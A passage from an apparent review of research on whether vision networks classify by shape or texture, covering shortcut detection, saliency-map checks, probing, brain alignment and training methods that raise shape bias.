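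Their best-known example was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarises the statistics of small image patches. It had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes, and recognised horses about as accurately as a deep network. But the relevance maps showed that much of its score for "horse" often came from a line of text at the edge of the picture that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the team removed the tag, the classifier no longer reported a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported one. The ordinary test had missed the fault because the test photographs came from the same source and had the same tags.

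Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups them automatically. The program shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size, links each one to those most similar to it, and calculates the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes these links. If the heatmaps fall into k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. Groups of real heatmaps are rarely so separate, but a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump still suggest the number of groups.

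For "horse", the analysis found four groups. In one, the relevance fell on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two, it fell on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The analysis also exposed a fault in the deep network that the team had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. The network required square images, so the team had padded the edges of non-square ones. In aeroplane pictures this padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding style strongly affected the network's output.

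These are strong cases because the researchers altered the cue they suspected from the heatmaps and saw the classifier's answer change. Clustering helped because the tag and the padding appeared in much the same place in many pictures, though a person still had to look at each group and decide whether its cue was legitimate.

### Comparing heatmaps with the regions people use

To compare heatmaps with human vision, researchers need a record of which regions people find useful. Drew Linsley and colleagues collected one with *ClickMe*, an online game in which players painted over the parts of a photograph they considered most informative about its label. The game revealed the painted parts to a network, and players did better if the network soon recognised the object. The game produced nearly half a million maps for ImageNet photographs.

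Thomas Fel, Linsley and colleagues (2022) used these maps in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*. For 84 networks, they calculated how strongly the score depended on each pixel and compared the resulting ranking of regions by importance with people's rankings, using agreement between people as the standard. The networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy had become progressively less like people. Data on how well observers recognise objects when only some of the important regions are visible showed the same trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people.

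One possible reason is that very accurate networks use cues that people cannot see or do not notice, such as the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. But the more accurate networks also differ from the older ones in architecture, and some architectures may give noisier gradient maps. A noisy map correlates less with a human map even if the network uses the same region as people do.

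Fel and colleagues then trained networks to agree with the human maps, using a method they called the *neural harmonizer*. In simplified form, its loss is

L = classification loss + λ Σₗ ‖z(Pₗ(g)) − z(Pₗ(h))‖²

where g is the network's map and h is the human map of the same image. Pₗ shrinks a map to a coarser scale l, z puts the two maps on a common numerical scale, and λ sets how much agreement counts. Comparing several scales means that a network can get credit for using roughly the right region without matching every brushstroke.

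Networks trained this way agreed more with people and also classified ImageNet photographs more accurately, so the trade-off is avoidable. An improvement in the map score alone would be weak evidence of a changed criterion, because the training directly rewards it. The trained networks also moved closer to people in how well they recognised partly revealed objects, which is stronger evidence.

Even perfect agreement between the maps would not show whether the network uses shape or texture. Suppose the player and the network both mark a cat's face. The face includes the outline of the ears, the arrangement of the eyes and nose, and the fur, and the network may be using any of these.

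### When heatmaps mislead

Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that, at a minimum, a map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. To test this, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output.

Plain gradient maps changed after randomisation, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late convolutional layer. But maps from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative signals on the way back to the image, hardly changed when the higher layers were random. These maps look convincing because they trace the object's contours, much as an edge detector does. Maps from gradient times input can also still resemble the object after randomisation, because the method multiplies every gradient by the image.

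Researchers disagree about how much a good map should change under this test. Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that strongly active units in the lower layers are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output even after the weights in the layers above them are randomized, so a faithful map would keep some of its structure. They also showed that a map of random noise can do well on the test. The test can therefore expose some bad methods, but it cannot rank the others by itself.

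Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested how well attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation reveal a shortcut to somebody who does not know what it is, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, in collections of medical images and dog photographs, so that they knew which networks relied on them. All three kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was the blur. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting an artefact that the network did not rely on.

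The horse classifier seems to contradict this, since nobody had suspected the tag, but the difference may lie in the kind of shortcut. A source tag or a hospital's marking on an X-ray occupies its own region of the image and appears in many of the pictures a user would inspect. Blur has no separate region, and a user who looks only at pictures without the planted cue has nothing to notice. Texture is closer to blur in this respect. A heatmap that covers a cat's body doesn't reveal that the network is using the fur, because a person would expect the evidence to be on the body anyway.

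### Probing and intervention

Researchers can examine the activity of a network's internal units to find out what the network extracts from a region. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the image from that activity while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new images, the property is *decodable*.

A network may not use all the information that a probe can decode from it. For example, a probe could read the shape s perfectly from the classifier with weights (0, 1/3), even though s has no effect on that classifier's answers. Finding that s has no effect requires an intervention, such as setting s to zero and observing that no answer changes.

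Real networks also contain shape information that they rarely use to classify images. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith, 2020) found that shape could be decoded from networks that classified most cue-conflict images by texture.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes on 25 vision transformers to study the separation of an object from its background, a step that comes before recognition. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on photographs to classify each small patch as object or background. They then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours, left the boundary where it was, and applied the same probes without retraining.

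Most of the probes remained accurate when the textures changed, and several lost no accuracy. Probes that depended on texture alone should have fallen to chance. Probes on networks with random weights did much worse than those on trained networks, so the ability comes from training. Probes on most of the networks trained to label objects lost considerably more accuracy than probes on the other networks, but they still did better than a rule that guessed from a patch's position.

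In further tests with artificial shapes, the probes nearly always labelled a region as the object if the other region surrounded it, and in most networks they also favoured convex regions. Symmetry, which helps people separate figure from ground, had no clear effect. Surroundedness and convexity are properties of an object's boundary, and the probes could use them even for shapes with no name. This is good evidence that the networks represent some shape beyond texture, but a network could represent which patches belong to a cat without using the cat's form to classify it.

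### How distant parts combine

Doshi and colleagues intervened in some vision transformers to find out how they recognise both pictures in an anagram. A transformer exchanges information between image patches by *attention*. In each layer, every patch computes a weighted average of signals from the other patches, giving more weight to the patches it matches best. Blocking some of these exchanges shows which ones recognition depends on.

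The team mainly studied DINOv2, one of the models that did well on the anagrams. The version they used divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. They restricted a chosen layer so that its patches could attend either only to neighbours within one or two steps or only to patches further away. In both conditions, a special unit that gathers information for the final answer kept access to the whole image.

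Restricting attention to close neighbours sharply reduced the anagram score, especially in the middle layers, while excluding close neighbours made little or no difference. Restricting attention to close neighbours had less effect on an ordinary vision transformer, which does much worse on the anagrams. The team also tested several sizes of DINOv2 by blocking long-range exchanges in all layers before or after a given point, and again the middle layers mattered most.

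However, the two conditions remove very different amounts of input. A patch has at most 12 neighbours within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, so the first restriction leaves it at most 13 of the 256 patches, including itself, while the second leaves it at least 243. Some of the damage may come from losing so much input, wherever it was. The effect was weaker on the ordinary transformer, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, although that network also started with a lower score and so had less to lose.

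Position matters as well as distance, since a network that received signals from far-off patches without knowing where they came from could not tell the wolf from the elephant. The standard transformer adds a learned code for each absolute position. Another method, *rotary encoding*, rotates the vectors that two patches compare by angles that depend on their positions. If q and k are the vectors at positions m and n, the comparison becomes

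(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · Rₙ₋ₘk

which depends only on the displacement n − m. Versions of the ordinary transformer with rotary encoding named both animals in 49 to 53% of pairs, about twice as many as the standard version.

In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) tracked position through the layers by separating it from each patch's content. In networks that did well on anagrams, the geometry of the positions stayed intact into the deeper layers, while information from distant patches changed how the network represented each part.

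In a convolutional network without attention, distant parts of an image can interact only in layers whose units respond to a large enough area. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that when Doshi trained versions of AlexNet to join fragments into contours, it was important for this area to grow gradually from layer to layer.

#### From pieces to animals

Doshi and colleagues also measured where the change from local to global information happens, using a method that works for any architecture. They compared three kinds of picture pair: a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces, and two wolves made of different pieces. At each layer, they calculated the similarity between the network's responses to the two pictures.

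In EVA-CLIP, one of the best models on the anagrams, the early layers responded most similarly to pictures made of the same pieces. Just past the middle layers, the responses to the two wolves started to become more similar. By the last layers, the responses to a wolf and an elephant were no more similar when the two pictures shared pieces than when they didn't. In ResNet-50, responses to pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar in every layer, and sharing a category raised similarity only slightly at the end.

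Across all the models, those with higher anagram scores had final layers that depended more on the category (correlation 0.80) and less on the pieces (−0.70). The first correlation is partly expected, because a network that names the animals correctly has to separate the categories somewhere. But DINOv2 networks, which had not learned any category names, showed the same pattern.

### Breaking activity into features

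A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what a layer represents. A *sparse autoencoder* describes the same activity using a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. If h is the activity at one place in the network, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz

and training adjusts E, b and D to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

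The first term makes the features in z sufficient to reconstruct h, and the second keeps most of them at zero. Other versions instead limit how many features can be active. Researchers then look at the images that most activate each feature and try to name what those images have in common.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., 2025) decomposed DINOv2 into 32,000 features and examined which ones different tasks used. Segmentation relied on boundary features, while classification used some that the paper calls "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in the image except on the object. A heatmap of such a feature would cover the background, so someone might wrongly conclude that the network recognises a rabbit by the grass around it.

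Researchers can test whether features affect the answer by changing them and running the rest of the network. Sonia Joseph and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* and found that only 10 to 15% of the features had a precise effect on the output. But suppressing chosen features improved performance on birds photographed against misleading backgrounds and on pictures containing words that misled the network. This method comes closer than a heatmap to identifying a criterion because it identifies which internal pattern mattered and confirms its effect by removing it.

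*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) reported that identical autoencoders trained on similar data can produce very different features, and proposed a more stable version. The features' names are only interpretations. A feature that responds to cat faces may depend on the fur or the ears, and finding out which requires the same altered pictures used to test the whole network.

### Representation or readout?

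If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", its representation may not encode the cat's shape, or the *readout*, the final step that turns the representation into a label, may give the shape too little weight. The distinction matters in practice because retraining the readout takes much less compute than retraining the representation.

Several results suggest that the failures arise in the readout. Cutler and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a vision transformer, which then classified nearly all their shaded objects correctly, though it was trained and tested on the same objects. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) likewise found that networks trained on photographs could recognise drawings after only their later layers were retrained on drawings, so the early and middle layers already contained the information needed. Such networks' failures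 on drawings may therefore reveal little about the shape information in their earlier layers.

The anagram results suggest the opposite. DINOv2 learns without labels, so it can name animals only through a classifier fitted to its representation after training. It still does far better than the ordinary transformer, which was trained with labels throughout. Since a simple readout was enough for DINOv2 but not for the ordinary transformer, their representations must differ in how accessible they make the arrangement of parts. Similarly, in Lonnqvist and colleagues' experiment with fragmented drawings, fitting a new readout raised networks' accuracy but left it well below people's.

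The answer depends on the network and on what "shape" means. Ordinary networks seem to represent contours and individual outlines better than the labels they assign suggest. For the arrangement of parts, at least in ResNet-50, the problem starts before the network assigns a label. Even a good readout score is only a lower bound on what the representation contains, because a more powerful readout might recover more, but a sufficiently powerful readout does the recognition itself.

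### Texture-like representations in the visual cortex

Networks trained on photographs are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, which many researchers have taken as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects in similar ways. Their predictive accuracy is puzzling if people rely on shape and the networks often do not. One proposed explanation is that much of the visual cortex also represents objects in a texture-like way.

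Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner (2022) tested whether people and models could tell a photograph of an object from synthetic pictures that contained the same complex features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the real object. Models based on activity in the category-selective regions of their visual cortex could not, and neither could networks trained on ImageNet. A readout fitted to the particular image was better at separating natural from scrambled arrangements, which shows that the information was present.

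*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* found a similar bias in macaques. The researchers recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the object recognition pathway, while the monkeys viewed objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. They could decode both shape and texture from the recordings, but texture more accurately. When they used the recordings to match a sample object to either one with the same shape or one with the same texture, the neural responses consistently favoured texture, about as strongly as networks did. The study suggests that the preference for shape arises from further processing, perhaps in areas beyond the inferior temporal cortex.

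Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested the link with networks directly. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they viewed photographs, versions with the background removed, and synthetic textures made from the photographs. They measured how much the brain's responses differed between each pair of images, then predicted these differences from the activity of five networks.

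When people saw the original photographs, the networks' responses to the photographs predicted brain activity only marginally better than the networks' responses to the textures did, although the textures contained no recognisable objects. Prediction was best when people saw the textures. Loke and colleagues concluded that the networks predict brain activity largely because both networks and brains are sensitive to texture. However, the textures were made by matching the internal statistics of VGG-19, which is closely related to some of the networks tested. This probably helped those networks respond similarly to a photograph and its texture. People also viewed each image passively for a tenth of a second, so the experiment did not measure the brain activity that leads to naming an object.

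Loke and four colleagues published *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* in *Current Biology* in August 2026. One of its starting points is that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting neural responses, as it should if networks matched brains because both recognise objects in the same way. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* starts from the same discrepancy but attributes the match to the separation of objects from their surroundings.

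#### Evidence that the match is more than texture

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared how neurons in macaques respond to textures and objects. They showed a monkey images from two image generators, one that makes texture-like patterns and one, BigGAN, that makes realistic objects. A search algorithm then altered the images over many rounds to raise the firing rate at a chosen recording site. The table gives the number of searches that significantly raised the firing rate.

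| Area | Texture-like images | Object images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (first cortical stage) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the best images of both kinds drove the neurons about equally. The images usually shared a local motif, such as a curved brown edge that formed a bird's neck in one and stood alone in the other, which suggests that these neurons respond to parts of objects rather than whole objects. The neurons responded more to textures at first and more to objects later. Units in convolutional networks responded more strongly to the texture-like images at every layer Wang and Ponce tested, including the final one that assigns labels. The networks thus seem to match the early part of the brain's response better than the later part.

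Brain recordings also contain information about where local features are. *Look Closer, Align Better* (2026) trained a program to identify, from scalp recordings, which of 200 photographs a person was looking at. The program described each photograph by CLIP's features and by measurements of edges, texture and contour in nine regions, and it chose the right photograph 95% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these measurements among the regions of each image, accuracy fell to 81%. A purely texture-like signal should not have been so sensitive to position. But the position of an edge is already available in V1, so the result does not show that the brain had put the parts together.

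Some of the properties that networks share are higher-level. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) analysed how 162 models represent similarities between objects, breaking these similarities down into dimensions. The dimensions that recurred across models were more conceptual than those peculiar to one model, and models with more of the shared dimensions better predicted macaque inferior temporal activity and people's similarity judgements. Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* also found that shared dimensions reflect meaning as well as simple image statistics. These findings only slightly weaken the claim that texture explains the whole match, because texture can itself indicate a concept, as fur indicates an animal.

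#### What predicting the brain can establish

A network can predict brain activity from properties that play no part in its decisions. Sexton and Love (2022) therefore proposed a stricter test, which replaces a network's own activity with brain activity and checks whether the network still classifies the object correctly. Activity from every stage of the visual pathway worked best when inserted into the network's later layers, so even early visual areas carry information about an object's category, possibly because later areas send signals back to them.

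Using a model to control neurons is another strict test of it. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. They performed differently when researchers used them to design images meant to set monkeys' neurons to chosen firing levels.

A good match to the brain also does not guarantee human-like perception of texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) found no connection between convolutional networks' Brain-Score results and how closely their texture representations matched human perception. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that three vision transformers were better than a convolutional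 network at predicting how well people recognise textures. Two systems can therefore both rely on texture and still group textures differently.

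## What moves a network's criterion towards the human one

To find out what affects a network's criterion, researchers change one part of its training or design, keep the rest the same and repeat the tests, mostly with cue-conflict images. But shape bias can rise without the network becoming more sensitive to how parts fit together, so it matters whether its results on other tests improve too.

### Stylised images

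Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet training photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A cat might take on the brushstrokes of a seascape but keep the label "cat", so surface pattern no longer predicted the class. Tests with BagNets confirm that the repainting removed most of the useful local evidence. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary test photographs, but one trained and tested on stylised pictures with the same patch size did so for only 10%.

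Training on the stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows how this and two mixed kinds of training affected accuracy on ordinary photographs, and how well detectors built on each network located objects in PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised pictures | 60.2% | 70.6 |
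| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the better detection to a more shape-based representation. But the network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% and still detected objects no better than the ordinary network. The greater variety of the mixed training set is at least as good an explanation.

The network trained only on stylised pictures performed better under almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes of contrast, but did worse on blurred images. In the tests of form described earlier, stylised training had little effect on the anagram scores, and people found the network's metamers just as hard to recognise.

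### Crops, colour and noise

Stylised paintings are unnatural training images, so Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for milder changes with the same effect. They first tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape at all by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The label was either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

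The team then examined *augmentation*, the random alteration of training images. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline. When the team cropped the centre of every photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell by six points.

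They also distorted colours, blurred images and added noise. Each row of this table adds to the changes in the row above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
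| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent changes, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

By the end, the network named the shape over three times as often, so the higher ratio was not just due to a loss of texture recognition. But colour distortion alone produced most of the gains on sketches while barely changing shape bias, and the last step raised shape bias by over 13 points without improving results on sketches.

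The training task mattered less than image augmentation. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37%, against 22% for ordinary training with labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained with labels and SimCLR's heavy augmentation, the shape bias was 40%, so the improvement comes from the augmentation rather than the absence of labels.

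### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with almost no colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the way human sight matures when training networks. They gathered measurements of vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each ability. They then assigned each pass through the training data an age in months, and adjusted the blur, contrast and colour of each image to suit that age. In one version, each pass added two months.

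For acuity, it applied a Gaussian blur of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100x)

where w is the image's width in pixels and x is the acuity as a fraction. In an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity of 20/20 gives 0.3.

For contrast, the program used a Fourier transform to split the image into waves, from broad to fine, and deleted all those with less power than

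T = P · β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

where P is the power of the strongest wave and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how strict the cutoff is at birth, and λ sets how soon it starts to relax with age. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0 at birth, every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power disappears.

For colour, the program mixed the photograph with a greyscale copy:

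image = (1 − S) · grey + S · colour

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. All tests used unaltered images, whatever age the network had reached.

The main experiments used ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The gentlest version of the diet raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version that most favoured shape reached 0.90, within the human range, but lost even more accuracy. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

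Contrast mattered more than blur, the focus of most earlier attempts to imitate infant vision. Maturing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone and 0.85 for all three together. Lu and colleagues suggest that weak waves mostly carry texture, while strong, broad ones carry the overall structure of an object. When the team shuffled the ages, the network made fewer shape choices, even though it saw the same range of alterations.

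The network was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under the strongest noise, and its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack rose from 11% to 39%. It kept much more of its accuracy on blurred pictures, which is less surprising because it had trained on blurred pictures.

The most informative result comes from IllusionBench, a set of scenes whose elements together form a recognisable shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on style-transferred images did so in 14.3%. The network trained on the most shape-favouring diet reached 36.2%, which is still poor by human standards. Because these shapes depend on overall arrangement, the network seems to have learned something about form from this diet that stylised training did not provide.

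Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, also started with simpler pictures, training a small ResNet on line drawings made from the photographs in STL-10, a ten-class collection, and then on the photographs themselves. Compared with training on photographs alone, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.6% on photographs and from 16.7% to 29.5% on drawings. Li and colleagues also report a stronger shape bias. But the network lost some of what it had learned from the drawings, since a network trained only on drawings recognised 62.6% of them. In a test on ImageNet with a different network, accuracy rose by only one point.

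### Learning what images look like

Through *discriminative* training, an ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A *generative* model instead learns what images look like, but it can still classify them. A diffusion model, for example, can add noise to a picture and check which class name best helps it remove the noise.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports the shape bias of three text-to-image generators on cue-conflict images: 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. All three beat the previous record holder, the vision transformer ViT-22B, despite being smaller and having less training data. But generators differ from classifiers in more than their training objective. Imagen, for instance, first shrinks each picture, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* found that blurring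 a discriminative model's input in a similar way can make its errors more like people's than Imagen's are.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They used the Joint Energy Model, which had done well in Golan and colleagues' experiment with controversial images. It rests on the identity

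log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right rewards correct labels and the second rewards a good model of images. One network can supply both. If f_y is its score for label y, the usual softmax of the scores gives p(y | x), and the sum of e^(f_y) over all labels is proportional to p(x). The team trained 11 networks to maximise

(1 − α) · log p(y | x) + α · c · log p(x)

averaged over the training images, where c keeps the two terms' influence on the weights comparable. At α = 0 the network only learns labels, and at α = 1 it only learns images.

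On all six comparisons with people, the best network lay between these extremes. The best α was about 0.3 for matching human maps of important regions and 0.8 for matching how people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures. It was around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other tests, which included error consistency on distorted images.

Some of this pattern was unavoidable, because a network with α = 1 never learns labels and so can't do well on tests that require them. On cue-conflict images, shape bias kept rising with α, reaching about 0.7 in the best mixed networks, so the reported optimum in the middle depends on including accuracy as well as shape bias. The gloss result is more convincing, because judging how shiny a surface looks requires no object label. An even mixture did best, and the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, although an earlier study had credited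 generative learning with human-like gloss perception.

The mixed networks' error consistency was still lower than that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' broader training data and use of language.

### Captions and prompts

Captions might encourage a network to rely on shape because they describe objects rather than surfaces. SigLIP's high anagram score fits this, but DINOv2 also scored well and was trained without text, so language is not necessary for the improvement.

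Many vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model, which answers questions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested various models of this kind on the original cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Most scored higher than a widely used CLIP encoder, which scored roughly 60%, and the paper concludes that adding language changes how models use visual cues.

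The closest comparison, between each model and its own encoder, shows no consistent shift towards shape. Of 11 models, only four differed significantly from their encoders, two towards shape and two towards texture. The language model evidently affects how much a system relies on shape or texture, but the direction of the effect depends on the system.

Prompt wording can also change whether a model classifies by shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues had a language model write and revise prompts to push shape bias up or down. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, its shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. Prompts were usually better at steering models towards texture than towards shape. The search used the same images as the final test, so these figures don't show how well the prompts would work on new images. People respond to instructions too, but those whom Geirhos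 and colleagues told to report texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

#### Cues that prompts cannot reach

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts. One combined the coarse structure of one object's picture with the fine detail of another's. People chose the coarse object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61% of the time. (People took part online, and how far they sit from the screen affects how much fine detail they see.)

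A suitable prompt could make the models choose either side almost every time when the left and right of an image conflicted, or when an object conflicted with text written over it. The best prompts raised the rate at which the four main models chose coarse structure to only 56% to 68%. Showing the models five worked examples hardly helped with any of the conflicts.

Gavrikov and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and found a likely reason. The probes identified the left and right objects almost perfectly, but reached at most 72% accuracy on the coarse and fine objects. A prompt can't easily select information that the encoder doesn't provide in a usable form.

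The team therefore trained 32 extra vectors, called *steering tokens*, and added them to the image patches inside the encoder without changing the model's weights. On new classes, two models then classified images by the coarse object about 99% of the time, a much stronger preference than humans show. Other tokens could make the same models favour fine detail. The experiment shows that the preference is adjustable, but because the tokens were trained directly on conflict images, a high score on such images is weak evidence of human-like vision.

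#### Language during training

Language can also guide an image classifier that never reads text when it is used. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, compared two ways of doing this. In *explicit* guidance, a frozen language model turns a description of each class into a vector, and training adds a penalty

(λ/N²) ‖Sᵥ − Sₗ‖²

where Sᵥ holds the similarities between N images' features and Sₗ the similarities between the descriptions of their classes. If the descriptions of "cat" and "dog" are alike, the network should also represent pictures of cats and dogs alike. In *implicit* guidance, the image features pass through a frozen piece of a language model before classification, with no added penalty.

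Explicit and implicit guidance both shifted networks' choices on cue-conflict images towards shape and helped them withstand stylised textures. Both also reduced the use of other shortcuts. In one test, where the training data contained mostly blonde women and non-blonde men, accuracy on non-blonde women was 27.7% with ordinary training, 47.7% with explicit guidance and 53.8% with implicit guidance. But on photographs of water birds against land backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and 20.2% with implicit guidance, so the networks still relied heavily on the background.

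Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on ordinary images, from 58.7% to 65.6% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Implicit guidance raised it less there and lowered it on the two CIFAR collections. Language may not be the only cause of implicit guidance's effects, because Gowda and colleagues used a different optimiser for it and the inserted block changes the architecture.

### Does the architecture have to change?

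*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that more data and augmentation will not eliminate texture bias in feed-forward convolutional networks. Each filter covers a small area, and *pooling*, which merges neighbouring responses, discards their exact positions. Kayyam therefore calls for other designs, such as networks with feedback connections or ones that explicitly represent how parts relate to wholes.

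The supporting experiment used images 28 pixels wide that contained either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. Shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly in training. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

The experiment clearly demonstrates a preference, but it is weak evidence that convolution causes it, because a vision transformer and a plain network without convolution also did better with texture alone. The training used no augmentation, so the experiment could not show whether augmentation would have helped. A convolutional network with sparser activity relied more on shape, but this advantage disappeared on textured digits and clothing.

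Evidence from larger networks counts against a fixed limit on shape preference. ResNet-50's shape bias has ranged from about 20% to 90% depending on its training images, with no change in architecture. A modern training recipe also more than doubled the accuracy it retained when its input was cut up and shuffled. Changing only the architecture has often had little effect. Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention and measured a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for the original. Two networks with recurrent connections modelled on the visual system scored 37% and 20%.

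Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact. The anagram results partly support this, since methods that greatly raised shape bias hardly improved performance on them. The best models were all transformers, but an ordinary transformer did only slightly better than ResNet-50, so a transformer design is not enough either. Convolutional networks can also learn to join fragments into contours with suitable training, and the developmental diet quadrupled ResNet-50's success on hidden shapes. A new architecture might still make global shape easier to learn, but the claim that convolutional networks cannot learn it without one is too strong.

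### Larger and more accurate models

For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted activity in the primate brain better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that this relationship has reversed. On Brain-Score, networks' match to neurons in the inferior temporal cortex improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined as accuracy rose further. At the peak, the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses.

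Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in hundreds of other networks, using neural recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. As networks became more accurate, their match to the neurons rose and then fell, as did their agreement with human maps of important image regions. EVA-02, a 2023 model that recognised objects more accurately than people, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, size, architecture and amount of training data didn't explain which ones matched the neurons better. Training on the human maps improved the match, so Linsley and colleagues see the decline as avoidable.

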